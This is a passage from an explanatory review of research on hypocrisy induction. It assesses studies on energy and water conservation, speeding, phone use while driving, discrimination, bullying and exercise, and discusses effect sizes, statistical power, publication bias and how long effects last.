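Kantola and colleagues noted that they had no group whose letter mentioned duty but not high consumption. They therefore could not tell whether people were responding to the inconsistency or to being reminded of what they valued, a question the pool study also left unanswered. They thought the interview itself had reminded every group of its values to some degree, so any effect of the letter had to be in addition to that.

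When the researchers surveyed respondents afterwards, 69 percent of the dissonance group said they had tried to reduce their electricity use, as did 65 percent of those who had received only the tips and the notice. But over the four weeks, the group with only the tips and the notice used just 3 percent less than the control group, a difference that was not significant. Nobody in the dissonance group returned the postcard asking for more information, compared with 23 percent of those who got the notice without the reminder of duty. The dissonance group still used the least electricity, so judging the letters by the postcards would have given the false impression that the reminder discouraged saving.

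When interviewers asked again about the duty to save electricity, 61 percent of the dissonance group strongly agreed, compared with 76 to 87 percent in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .07), but it is a warning sign for dissonance theory. Some people may have responded to the letter by deciding that saving electricity was a little less of a duty than they had thought. Hypocrisy induction should make this harder because it asks people to advocate the standard publicly.

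### Water in Melbourne

The Melbourne study, *Residential Water Use* (Aitken, McMahon and colleagues, 1994), repeated the idea with water. It first looked at why some homes use more than others. In 264 households, the number of residents, washing machine loads and property value together accounted for 60 percent of the variation in consumption, while attitudes, habits and values predicted it very poorly. Hypocrisy induction is meant to address this gap between belief and behavior, but the finding also shows its limits, because caring about saving water doesn't change how many people live in a house.

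They then divided 226 households into a control group, a group that received feedback on its water use, and a group that received feedback with a dissonance message. *Reducing Residential Water Consumption with Feedback in Melbourne, Australia*, a summary by the environmental behavior change consultancy McKenzie-Mohr & Associates, describes the cards that the experimenters delivered by hand. The cards reminded residents that they had completed a questionnaire and agreed with statements about their responsibility to conserve. They also showed the household's average consumption next to an average for homes of a similar size, which the researchers had made artificially low.

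That false average makes the effect of dissonance hard to isolate. A family that is told it uses far more than similar families has a reason to cut back whether or not it remembers the questionnaire. Consistent with this, high-consuming households reduced their use significantly whether they received feedback alone or feedback with the dissonance message. Homes that already used little water did not cut back substantially. McKenzie-Mohr & Associates put the reduction among high users at 4.3 percent.

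Even that fall among high users means little unless it is larger than the fall among high users who received no card. A household that uses an unusually large amount of water in one period is likely to use less in the next, for instance because guests have left or someone has fixed a leak. The study also ran from June to August, winter in Melbourne, when there is less garden watering to cut.

### Compared with ordinary feedback

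Later research tested feedback without a dissonance message. In *Optimal Delivery of Social Norms Feedback to Reduce Household Water Consumption*, Ramli, Brick and Abera (2025) sent English households reports that compared their water use with their neighbors'. Across two experiments, with 13,047 and 18,896 households, the reports reduced consumption by about 2 percent. Only the paper reports worked; emails had no effect. The utilities enrolled customers automatically, whereas the residents in Perth had agreed to an interview and to have their meters read.

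Earlier feedback trials that Ramli and colleagues cite mostly cut household water use by between 1.8 and 6 percent. The 4.3 percent cut in Melbourne falls inside that range, so there is no sign that reminding people of their own views made feedback more effective. The dissonance group in Perth saved 12 percent over four weeks relative to the control group, well above the 2 to 2.4 percent that Ramli and colleagues cite for American energy reports. But Kantola and colleagues had picked heavy users with air conditioning in hot weather, who had more to cut, and small studies often produce large estimates by chance.

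Small feedback studies show how far off such estimates can be. *Effectiveness of smart-meter based consumption feedback in curbing household water use*, by Sønderlund, Smith and colleagues, reviewed 21 papers and found an average reduction of 12 percent, about six times the figure from the large English trials. In one of the reviewed studies, 28 households in New South Wales received detailed reports on their water use and 29 did not. Over the winter, the households with reports used 20.3 percent less water than before, but the others also used 12.7 percent less. In the summer comparison, both groups used more water than before. Use rose 12 percent in the households with reports and 3 percent in the others. None of these differences between the groups was significant.

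Like the Perth study, a Queensland trial described by Sønderlund and colleagues compared different kinds of message. The researchers divided 221 households among a control group, one that received water-saving tips, one that received tips and learned what similar households were doing, and one that received tips and detailed feedback on its own water use. The three groups that received messages used about 8 percent less water than the control group, with no differences among them, but the savings disappeared within a year.

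## Which other behaviors has it been tried on?

Researchers have tried hypocrisy induction on speeding, phone use while driving, discrimination, school bullying, exercise and donations to environmental causes. People who went through it usually said they would behave better, more so than people in the control groups. Few researchers observed what people did afterward. The best evidence that behavior changed comes from a driving simulator, but the groups in that experiment may have differed from the start. Many of the experiments had no advocacy-only or reminder-only group, so they cannot separate the effect of advocating a behavior from the effect of being reminded of lapses.

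### Speeding

Hypocrisy induction has been tried on speeding, which many drivers disapprove of but do anyway. In *I know what I have to do, but* (2004), Valérie Fointiat measured its effect by asking participants whether they would be willing to have a recording tachometer, a device that logs how a car is driven, fitted in their own cars. According to McCartan's doctoral thesis, *Using cognitive dissonance inducing interventions to change drivers’ attitudes towards speeding* (University of Strathclyde, 2019), 38 percent of those who had gone through the procedure were willing, compared with 11 percent of the control group. Fointiat also gave participants feedback that either threatened or strengthened their view of themselves, and the procedure worked better with the threatening kind.

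Agreeing to carry a recording device is a bigger commitment than ticking a box about good intentions, but drivers who agree may still speed. According to McCartan, willingness accounts for only about half of the differences between drivers in how much they later speed.

In her 2008 experiment, Fointiat asked 93 students at the University of Provence to volunteer to hand out flyers for a road safety campaign. Some had first written an essay in favor of obeying the driving rules, then listed their own offenses, such as speeding. Eight of the 24 students who had done both agreed, compared with 6 of the 24 who had only written the essay and 4 of the 25 who had done neither. The difference of two volunteers between the first two groups is far too small to show that listing offenses had any effect beyond that of the essay.

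Fointiat nevertheless concluded that both steps were necessary. She reached this conclusion by combining these students with another group, who had worked out their arguments together before each listed their own offenses. In that group, 14 of 22 volunteered. Even with the groups combined, the advantage over the essay alone fell just short of significance (p = .06).

### Speeding in a simulator

McCartan wanted to measure speeding itself. She also wanted participants suited to the procedure, since earlier experiments had often included people who did not have the problem behavior or did not disapprove of it. She screened 673 people with an online questionnaire and kept the 257 who said they exceeded the limit fairly often and held negative attitudes toward speeding. Of these, 164 came to the laboratory. They were mostly students, with an average age of 26.

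The experimenters randomly assigned the drivers to three groups. They told the hypocrisy group that their questionnaires showed socially desirable attitudes but also occasional speeding, then asked for help designing materials to promote safer driving. Each driver chose and ranked the five best reasons for keeping to the limit from a list of ten. Nearly nine in ten chose the lower risk to pedestrians and other road users. For the reminder step, drivers were given a list of 20 situations, such as being late or having another car close behind, and ranked the five in which they had sped most often over the past month.

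The advocacy-only group also ranked reasons for obeying the speed limit, then ranked the five situations in which they thought obeying it was most important. They therefore considered the same list of situations without having to think about their own speeding. The third group read an information sheet about speeding and accidents.

Everyone then drove about seven miles of simulated city road with a 30 mph limit. McCartan put traffic only in the oncoming lane, so drivers could go as fast as they liked. The simulator recorded how much of the route each person drove above 30.5 mph, a threshold that allowed for small variations in speed around the limit. A month later, 112 of the 164 drivers retook the questionnaire about their speeding, which used a scale from 1 (never) to 9 (very often).

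| Group | Share of simulator route above the limit | Self-reported speeding before | Self-reported speeding a month later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 10% | 3.97 | 3.42 | −0.55 |
| Advocacy only | 22% | 4.88 | 4.32 | −0.56 |
| Information sheet | 26% | 4.67 | 4.58 | −0.09 |

The simulator figures cover all 164 drivers, and the self-reports cover the 112 who finished. In her text, McCartan gives the simulator shares as 12, 20 and 25 percent, perhaps because she adjusted those averages for how much drivers said they sped beforehand.

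McCartan needed the adjustment because, in the full sample, drivers in the hypocrisy group had reported 0.7 to 0.8 of a point less speeding than the other two groups even before the intervention. Random assignment would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand tries, so either this was a rare chance result or something went wrong in the assignment.

This matters most for the results a month later. McCartan adjusted for the starting difference and found a significant difference among the groups (p = .006). But this kind of adjustment assumes that part of any early gap will close by itself, as chance gaps tend to do. Here the gap between the hypocrisy and advocacy-only groups was 0.91 before the session and 0.90 a month later, as both groups reported speeding less by about the same amount. Ranking reasons for obeying the limit may have helped, but these figures show no sign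 that the reminder helped any further.

The simulator result is stronger because it doesn't depend on what drivers said about themselves. The hypocrisy group drove above the speed limit for less than half as much of the route as the advocacy-only group, and the three groups differed significantly after adjustment (p = .013). But nobody drove the simulator before the session, so earlier differences could only be adjusted for using the questionnaire, which is an imperfect guide to how someone drives.

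The drivers also knew that the study was about speeding. The experimenter had told only the hypocrisy group, a few minutes before they drove, that their answers showed them breaking the limit. Some may have slowed down because they thought the experimenter was checking. Telling them also departed from the usual procedure, in which people notice the inconsistency for themselves. The hypocrisy group drove more slowly but did not report feeling more uncomfortable than the others.

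In a parallel experiment, McCartan used induced compliance, having drivers who liked speeding argue against it. Their attitudes changed and they reported less speeding a month later, but they drove no more slowly in the simulator. McCartan and Elliott (2018), in *Using cognitive dissonance inducing interventions to change drivers' attitudes*, also report an online trial of each method. Hypocrisy induction reduced speeding both face to face and online, whereas induced compliance changed attitudes without reducing speeding. The face-to-face hypocrisy trial is the one in the thesis, so only the online hypocrisy trial adds new evidence.

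### Phones at the wheel

Young drivers who use their phones while driving generally know about the danger and the fines. Gauld, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *An exploration of the effectiveness of in-person and online versions*, studied 153 drivers aged 17 to 25. Drivers in the treatment groups advocated the safe behavior and identified times when they had used a phone while driving. Half the groups met an experimenter and half took part online, with a control group for each format.

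Drivers who went through the procedure reduced their intention to use a phone and their phone use (presumably self-reported) more than the control groups did. They were also more likely to take or request a flyer about distracted driving. The online version aroused more dissonance than the face-to-face version, and it would be much cheaper to use on a large scale. But neither setting had a group that only advocated or was only reminded of its lapses.

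Gauld has since led a larger trial, which the University of Newcastle's *Driving down phone use behind the wheel* (2026) announced in March. Her team randomly assigned 175 Australian drivers aged 18 to 25 to the online hypocrisy procedure, an educational website, both, or neither. The website's short videos challenged excuses such as "I can multitask" and "I only check it at red lights." Such excuses are one way to escape the discomfort that a reminder of past lapses is supposed to cause.

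The drivers who got both the hypocrisy procedure and the website did best. A week later, 73 percent of them said they had cut down on using their phones, and 67 percent still said so after a month. The university did not give these percentages for the other three groups, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the treatment. Some drivers in the control group probably reported using their phones less too, since they had answered questions about a habit they knew to be dangerous and illegal. The figures also don't show whether the hypocrisy procedure worked without the website.

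### Discrimination

Hypocrisy induction has been tried on prejudice. People who sincerely oppose prejudice may still treat minorities worse without noticing. Psychologists call them aversive racists and identify them by low scores on explicit prejudice (what they openly endorse) and high scores on implicit prejudice (measured with indirect tests). They are nearly ideal participants for the procedure because they may fall short of a value they sincerely hold. Son Hing, Li and Zanna looked for people with this pattern of prejudice toward Asians in *Inducing Hypocrisy to Prejudiced Responses among Aversive Racists* (2002). Mauduy and colleagues report that hypocrisy induction reduced budget cuts affecting Asian students in this study.

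*Hypocrisy Induction to Alter Selection Decisions among Aversive Racists* proposes extending the technique to hiring. It predicts that aversive racists will rate Black applicants below White applicants with comparable credentials, while people low in both explicit and implicit prejudice will rate them about the same. The comparison helps test the theory, because people whose conduct matches their views should have nothing to feel hypocritical about.

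Mauduy and colleagues noted that in the two decades after the 2002 experiment, nobody else had used hypocrisy induction against discrimination. They tested it with 80 white students in France, focusing on the treatment of French people of foreign origin. The students read the results of a supposed survey at their university instead of giving a speech or signing anything. One group was told that over 80 percent of students shared out housing and education benefits equally, another that most students thought it wrong to favor people of French origin, and a third was told both. The students then answered questions about five kinds of lapse, including avoiding a foreign person, staring at one or being wary of one, and gave details of when and where each had last happened.

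The researchers first asked how many half hours each student would spend handing out flyers for an antidiscrimination association, and took an email address so that the association could contact them. The control group, which had neither read the survey nor recalled any lapses, offered an average of 10.5 minutes. The groups that had read one survey result offered 25.5 and 30 minutes, and the group that had read both offered 45. The upward trend was significant (p = .004).

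The students then played Cyberball, a computer game in which players toss a ball to one another. Each student believed the other three players were fellow students, but a program controlled all of them. From their photographs, one was Black and two were white. The researchers looked at three things:

- **Share of throws.** Students in the control group threw to the Black player 29.8 percent of the time, and those who had read both survey results 32.4 percent. A fair share would be a third. The trend was not significant (p = .12). If a student had the ball about 15 times, the difference amounts to less than half a throw.
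- **Delay in including the Black player.** The control group made an average of 1.2 throws to white players before first throwing to the Black player, and the group with both results 0.8. This trend was just significant (p = .045).
- **Hesitation.** Students took longer to throw to the Black player than to the white players, and the extra delay was shorter after the procedure (p = .003).

The researchers argue that hesitation is hard to control deliberately, and that theirs is the first evidence that hypocrisy induction affects such behavior. They attribute the null result on throws to the control group already being close to fair, which left little room to improve. They also suspect that asking everyone to volunteer for an antidiscrimination association just before the game put all the students on their best behavior.

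The experiment does not show that recalling lapses mattered. Every treated group did both steps, so the students may have been responding only to news of what their classmates thought. The researchers also dropped five people who could recall no lapse, all from the treated groups, since they didn't ask the control group to recall any. With four outcomes and about 20 students in each group, one p-value of .045 is weak support. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for some of their measures and call for a replication.

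### School bullying

Mauduy and Mange (2023), in *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm*, tested the procedure on 191 middle school pupils, trying to get those who witness bullying to defend the victim. Unlike speeding, the lapse here is a failure to step in when someone else does wrong.

Pupils were in a control group or in one of two versions of the procedure. One version used a social norm, as is usual, and the other used a subjective norm, which in psychology means what the people who matter to you expect you to do. Pupils were asked immediately and again a month later how they would act toward a victim of bullying. The control group expressed the weakest intention to help, and the subjective-norm group the strongest. The second measurement is an improvement on most of these experiments. But these are stated intentions, and it is easier to say on a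 classroom questionnaire that you would stand up for a victim than to do it in front of the bully.

### Exercise and other health behaviors

In Cooper and Feldman's *Helping the “couch potato”* (2020), older adults advocated more exercise, and some then recalled times when they had chosen not to exercise. Those who did both raised their intention to exercise and saw exercise as more important in their own lives. Those who only advocated exercise did not raise their intentions. This is the clearest evidence in any of these newer domains that recalling lapses has an effect beyond advocacy alone, though it covers only what people said they would do.

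Lee (2016), in the University of South Florida dissertation *Development and Evaluation of a Hypocrisy Induction Intervention for Exercise*, measured physical activity as well as intentions to exercise. After two rounds of pilot testing, Lee compared 60 people who went through the procedure with 60 who did not. The first group intended to exercise more (d = 0.43, p = .02). Differences in self-reported exercise and objectively measured physical activity over the following week also favored the procedure, but they were smaller (effect sizes between 0.21 and 0.35) and not significant.

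We would expect this result whether the procedure had a small real effect on activity or none. With 60 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.3 only a little more than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 175 in each group. The procedure also had a larger effect on self-reported exercise among people with lower self-esteem. Aronson's account would suggest the reverse, since people with high self-esteem should be more troubled to find that they are hypocrites. But a difference between subgroups in a trial of 120 people could easily be due to chance.

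Researchers have also tried hypocrisy induction on other health behaviors. In 2008, Jeff Stone was working with the Arizona Cancer Center on sun protection and smoking. He told Medical Xpress that the sun protection studies were meant to make people think more favorably of sunscreen. Aronson, by contrast, had wanted to change behavior rather than opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Cooper and a graduate student, Logan Pearce, tried the technique on masks, distancing and vaccination. Princeton Alumni Weekly describes their sample as 101 people aged 18 to 67 in 18 countries, an average of fewer than six per country.

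### Donations to an environmental cause

Mauduy and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment by Daniel Priolo and others with an environmental standard. People gave more to an ecological association after the procedure, whether they had first considered what most people approve of or what most people do. Donating is real behavior that costs money, but like the condom purchases, it is a single act and need not lead people to correct the lapses they recalled.

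### Where behavior itself changed

The table separates what people said or promised from what researchers observed. A dash means there is no result of that kind to report.

| Behavior | Study | Stated intention, promise or self-report | Observed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | *I know what I have to do, but* | 38% willing to have a recording device fitted, against 11% | – |
| Obeying driving rules | Fointiat | 33% agreed to hand out flyers, against 25% for advocacy only and 16% for neither step | – |
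| Speeding | McCartan | Fell as much with advocacy only as with both steps | 10% of simulator route above the limit, against 22% for advocacy only |
| Phone use while driving | Gauld and colleagues | Intention and phone use fell more than in control groups | More took or requested a flyer |
| Phone use while driving | University of Newcastle | 73% reported less use after a week, with website added | – |
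| Discrimination | Son Hing and colleagues | – | Smaller budget cuts affecting Asian students |
| Discrimination | Mauduy and colleagues | Up to 45 minutes of volunteering offered, against 10.5 | Two of three Cyberball measures improved |
| Defending bullying victims | Mauduy and Mange | Higher intention | – |
| Exercise in older adults | Cooper and Feldman | Higher intention, but not with advocacy only | – |
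| Exercise | Lee | Higher intention (d = 0.43) | Small increase in activity, not significant |
| Environment | Priolo's 2016 experiment | – | Larger donations |

Behavior changed in three of these domains: speeding in the simulator, discrimination, and giving to an environmental cause. In each case, the researchers observed the change during the session or soon after it, in a setting they had arranged. Only Lee objectively measured people's everyday behavior over the following days, and found no significant change.

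## How large is the effect, and does it last?

Hypocrisy induction strengthened people's stated intentions by about three quarters of a standard deviation on average, compared with control groups. Their behavior also improved, though the general link between intentions and behavior suggests a gain only about half as large. Most of the experiments are small, which tends to inflate published effects. Few researchers have followed people for a month or more, and those who did usually found that the effect had shrunk or was no longer detectable.

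### Pooling the experiments

Priolo and colleagues collected 66 studies from 1984 to 2016 and kept 38, of which 29 were published and nine unpublished. They looked for unpublished work through professional associations and research networking websites, and by emailing researchers in the field. They kept only studies with a group that went through both steps of hypocrisy induction, and excluded studies of induced compliance, moral hypocrisy and vicarious hypocrisy, in which people see someone else fail to practice what that person preaches. From some studies they left out conditions that added a further treatment, such as a chance for participants to feel good about themselves for some other reason.

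They accepted journal articles, conference proceedings, book chapters and doctoral theses, but excluded three studies because they came from master's theses. That rule made the Michigan State condom experiment and Benson's undergraduate thesis ineligible. Both had followed students for a month and found no improvement in condom use or sexual risk. The rule is reasonable because student projects vary in quality, but here it excludes some of the least favorable evidence on behavior.

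The pooled effect on intention, as quoted in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, is a correlation of 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.46. It comes from 19 comparisons with 1,127 people in total. The correlation here is between which group a person was in and how strong an intention they stated. With groups of equal size, it converts to d as follows:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.70 / √(1 − 0.1225) ≈ 0.75

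The ends of the interval convert to about 0.45 and 1.04. Suppose a water office asks customers to rate, from 1 to 7, how firmly they intend to take shorter showers, and the average is 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An effect of 0.75 would raise the average to about 5.1, with an interval from 4.7 to 5.6. If the office picked at random one customer who had gone through the procedure and one who had not, the first would have the stronger intention about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the procedure had no effect.

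This average covers versions of the procedure that differ a good deal. A later meta-analysis, which Mauduy and Mange cite, found larger effects in studies whose advocacy step made the standard more prominent. Priolo and colleagues also found that the reminder step alone can increase intention and behavior, so comparing the full procedure with a control group does not show how much combining the advocacy and reminder steps adds.

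*Consistent or inconsistent?* is a useful check on the pooled figure because its researchers used that figure to plan their sample. To be cautious, they assumed a correlation of only 0.22, which required at least 192 people, and they analyzed data from 222 in three groups. Everyone read a text on carbon emissions and individual responsibility. One group then rated how often they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things in the past month, while the control group went straight to the final questions.

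The two groups' intentions to travel, shop and recycle more responsibly were identical, at 5.39 out of 7. If each group had about 74 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.4 points either way (d = 0.32), which excludes even the low end of the pooled estimate. But the control group had read the same text, so the comparison tests only what the reminder added. Participants also didn't have to advocate anything, and their intentions were already fairly high.

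### From intention to behavior

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, and then compared the two groups' behavior. Random assignment matters because people with stronger intentions may differ in other ways that also affect their behavior. On average, the treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behavior by d = 0.36, a little over half as much.

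A shortfall of this size is about what the usual correlation of 0.55 between intention and behavior would predict. Someone whose intention is one standard deviation stronger than average should be about 0.55 standard deviations above average in behavior, so raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behavior by 0.66 × 0.55, or 0.36. Even if people's intentions change as much as they say, their behavior will change less, because it also depends on habit, money, other people and whether they remember at the right moment.

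If the same ratio holds for hypocrisy induction, an effect of 0.75 on intention should come with an effect of about 0.41 on behavior. Shower times at the Santa Cruz pool had a standard deviation of about 123 seconds, so an effect of that size would save about 50 seconds, or a sixth of a five-minute shower. The swimmers who went through both steps saved 81 seconds, but the experiment was too small to distinguish 81 seconds from 50.

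Lee's exercise trial is one of the few experiments on hypocrisy induction that measured both intention and behavior in the same people, and its results fit the ratio fairly well. The effect on intention was 0.43, so by that ratio the effect on behavior should be about 0.23. Lee found effects between 0.21 and 0.35 across the measures of exercise and activity.

The projection of 0.41 is only a guide. Priolo and colleagues found that hypocrisy induction increased both intention and behavior, but Mauduy and colleagues note that only a minority of studies have used behavioral measures. The procedure might also change behavior without first changing intention. Swimmers who had just signed a flyer, for example, could turn off the tap without first forming a plan.

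### How small studies distort the picture

The 19 comparisons behind the pooled effect on intention averaged 59 people each, or about 30 per group if split evenly. The swimming pool study had 20 per group and the 1994 condom experiment about 18. Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, depends heavily on group size. The percentages below assume two equal groups and the usual 5 percent significance level.

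| People in each group | Chance of detecting d = 0.75 (pooled effect on intention) | Chance of detecting d = 0.41 (projected effect on behavior) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 24% |
| 30 | 81% | 35% |
| 60 | 98% | 60% |
| 94 | over 99% | 80% |

A typical experiment is therefore large enough to detect the effect on intention but would miss the projected effect on behavior about two times in three. Even if behavior changed by the projected amount, we would expect a study of this size to find stronger intentions but no significant change in behavior.

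Low power also inflates the effects that researchers detect. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to be about d = 0.52 or larger to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3, only about one study in five would reach significance, and those studies would report an average effect of around 0.65, more than twice the true one. If journals published only those studies, the average of the published results would be far too high, however many there were. This publication bias is why Priolo and colleagues looked for unpublished work.

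Research on a simpler technique shows how much missing studies can change an estimated effect. Asking people whether they intend or expect to do something makes them slightly more likely to do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* pooled 116 tests of this effect with almost 55,000 participants and found an average of d = 0.24. About 70 percent of the variation among the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that small studies with weak results have gone unpublished. Trim and fill, a statistical method that estimates how many studies are missing and what they would have found, added 18 studies and lowered the average to d = 0.15.

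Those tests averaged about 470 participants each, so they were far less exposed to the problem than experiments with 59. Their result also gives a baseline for judging hypocrisy induction. The reminder step consists largely of questions about participants' own behavior, so if the control group answers no questions before its behavior is measured, the questions alone could explain an advantage of 0.15 to 0.24. The projected 0.41 is larger, but perhaps not by much after correcting for inflated results.

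### The quality of the health studies

*Dissonance‐based interventions for health behaviour change* (Freijy and Kothe, 2013) reviewed health studies published up to March 2012 that tried to change behavior by creating dissonance, excluding those on clinical problems such as eating disorders. Of the 20 studies it covered, 14 used hypocrisy induction, according to a summary by the National Elf Service, a website that explains health research to practitioners. Four used induced compliance, and two used rarer methods. The topics included safe sex, smoking, sun protection, alcohol, exercise and driving.

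Freijy and Kothe concluded that hypocrisy induction was the most effective of the methods, and that its success did not obviously depend on the type of behavior. Most of the 20 studies had at least one significant effect on behavior, attitude or intention. That is a lenient test, because if a treatment does nothing and a researcher measures four unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Comparing the methods is also difficult because 14 studies used one of them and only six used any of the others.

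The reviewers also found that the risk of bias was often high, especially selection bias, which arises when groups differ from the start. Many reports gave too little detail about how researchers assigned people to groups for the reviewers to judge. We know that the groups in McCartan's driving experiment were uneven only because she measured speeding before the session and published the figures.

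Many of the studies relied on self-reports, and many recruited mainly college students. Women were the majority in 17 of the 20 studies, and five of those 17 included no men. The National Elf Service noted that participants may have reported improvements because they thought they ought to, and it called for objective measures and longer follow-up. This review's favorable conclusion adds little independent support to that of Priolo and colleagues, whose later meta-analysis covered the same years and probably many of the same experiments.

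### Replication and who ran the studies

Other well-known findings in social psychology have failed to replicate when many laboratories tested them together. Vaidis and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce the effect of choice in induced compliance. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) combined 25 replications of an influential experiment in which people cheated less after being reminded of a moral standard. Participants reported how many number puzzles they had solved, and could lie about it. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those given the moral reminder claimed an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those given a neutral one (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31), so the reminder did not reduce cheating to any useful degree.

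That experiment did not ask people to recall their own lapses, so its failure is not evidence against hypocrisy induction. The experiment does resemble the advocacy step in versions that only draw people's attention to a standard. All 25 laboratories followed one preregistered protocol. The researchers recorded their method before collecting any data, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

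Nobody appears to have run a many-laboratory replication of hypocrisy induction, and few studies of it appear to have been preregistered. Mauduy and Mange put their data and supplementary material online, so others can check their calculations, but this does not show that they chose their analysis before seeing the results.

A fairly small group of researchers has done much of the work. Aronson and his former students ran the early American experiments, and French groups have run many of the later ones. Priolo and Fointiat, two of the researchers behind the 2019 meta-analysis, had run their own experiments on the procedure, and Priolo also worked on the later meta-analysis of the advocacy step. This isn't improper, and they know the procedure well. But they had a stake in the answer and helped decide which studies counted, so a meta-analysis by outsiders would be more convincing.

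Sample sizes have started to improve. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* reports five experiments with 774 participants in total, or about 155 per experiment. Other recent studies are still small. Mauduy and colleagues calculated that their discrimination experiment, with 80 students in four groups, could reliably detect only effects of f = 0.37 or more. The statistic f measures how far apart the group averages are, and by convention 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large.

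### What remains after a month

Mauduy and Mange's bullying study has the most detailed figures on how the effect changes with time. The trend in pupils' intentions across the three groups, from the control group to the subjective-norm group, fell from 0.39 immediately after the procedure to 0.23 a month later, in standardized units, but was still significant (p = .04). Subtracting the published averages shows how far each version of the procedure was ahead of the control group, in points on a five-point scale:

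| Version of the procedure | Helping the victim, immediately | Helping the victim, a month later | Not standing by, immediately | Not standing by, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Subjective norm | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

After a month, the version based on what school staff expect kept most of its advantage on helping the victim, while the more usual version, based on what society approves of, had almost none left. The gap between the treated and control groups narrowed most for the intention not to stand by, mainly because the control group improved by 0.19 without any treatment. Answering questions about bullying may have made those pupils think about it, or the change may be due to chance. Tests of whether the effect faded, and whether it faded more for one kind of intention, were not significant, so the pattern in the table is only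 suggestive.

Mauduy and Mange also assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, to each version, and there were only eight classes, two of them in the control group. Classmates share teachers and friends, so their answers tend to be alike, and each pupil adds less information than an independent participant would. If as little as 5 percent of the variation in answers came from differences between classes, 191 pupils in classes of about 24 would provide only about as much information as 89 independent ones. The researchers checked for class differences and decided the analysis could ignore them, but eight classes are too few for that check to detect much.

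The evidence from other follow-ups is thinner, and most of it consists of people's reports about themselves:

| Time since the session | Study | What the researchers measured | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Lee | Physical activity, reported and objectively measured | A small advantage, not significant |
| 4 weeks | Kantola and colleagues | Electricity use, from meters | 12% less than the control group, but it is unclear how much the reminder of duty contributed |
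| 1 month | McCartan | Reported speeding | A reduction, but just as large with advocacy only |
| 1 month | University of Newcastle trial | Reported phone use while driving | 67% said they had cut down, against 73% after a week, with an educational website added |
| 1 month | Michigan State thesis | Reported sexual risk | No improvement over the other groups |
| 1 month | Benson | Motivation and reported condom use | Higher motivation, no increase in use |
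| 2 months | Trial with 150 undergraduates | Reported risky sexual behavior | The largest reduction after a motivational session, but no test of the separate steps |
| 90 days | 1994 condom experiment | Reported condom use | No significant difference |

Only Lee's activity measure and the Perth electricity meter readings did not rely on self-report, and the Perth letters did not ask people to advocate anything. So there is no good evidence, other than self-reports, that the full two-step procedure changes everyday behavior for as long as a month. No follow-up lasted longer than 90 days, but a water office or health service would want to know whether the effect lasts a year.

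These studies were not large enough to show that the effect disappears, either. If the procedure changes behavior by d = 0.41 at first, and the effect shrinks by two fifths over a month, like the trend in the bullying study, it would then be about 0.24. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a researcher would need about 270 people in each group still answering a month later. McCartan had 112 drivers left at that point, in three groups, after losing almost a third of her original sample.

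## Are both steps needed?

Hypocrisy induction probably does not always need both steps, because the reminder step can change people's intentions and behavior without the advocacy step. Advocacy does seem to add to the effect when it makes the standard prominent, but the evidence for this comes mainly from comparing different studies, which is weaker than randomly assigning people to strong or weak advocacy within one study.

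### What the pooled experiments show

On Aronson's account, people feel like hypocrites only if they have advocated a standard and then notice that they have not met it, so neither step should do much alone. Priolo and colleagues tested this by pooling the single-step groups from earlier experiments. According to Mauduy and Mange, who cite their results, advocacy-only groups did not differ significantly from control groups, as the theory predicts. The reminder-only results were surprising, and Priolo and colleagues cautiously concluded that the effect sizes "conform to the idea" that a reminder alone can increase both intention and behavior.

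A reminder might work alone because people already know the standard. During a drought, a swimmer who is asked "Do you always turn off the water while soaping?" knows the right answer. The question reminds her of both what she should do and what she has done, so signing a flyer would add little.

Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2023), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, looked at whether the need for both steps depends on how people carry out the advocacy step. They compared 16 studies in which that step brought the standard strongly to mind with 19 in which it did so weakly. In the studies with strong advocacy, the two-step groups had a moderate advantage (by convention, a d of about 0.5) over control groups and reminder-only groups. In the others, the advantage was weak or nonsignificant.

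The comparison with people who only recalled their lapses is important because it tests whether advocacy adds anything. In the 16 studies with strong advocacy, people who did both steps did better than this group, which suggests that it does.

Both meta-analyses can be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reminder alone is always worth d = 0.2, that strong advocacy adds 0.3, and that weak advocacy adds nothing:

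| Comparison | 16 studies with strong advocacy | 19 studies with weak advocacy | Average of all 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only against control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both steps against control | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Both steps against reminder only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 |

In the average study, the reminder accounts for most of the effect, 0.2 of the 0.34. This average would mislead anyone planning a campaign, because they can choose to use strong advocacy.

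The 35 studies in the 2023 comparison were not randomly assigned to strong or weak advocacy, so they may also differ in the behavior studied, the participants or the quality of the research. For instance, if the studies with strong advocacy were smaller, publication bias would have inflated their results more. Mauduy and colleagues also had to judge which studies had strong advocacy, and several of these researchers favor the norm-based explanation of hypocrisy induction, which predicts this result.

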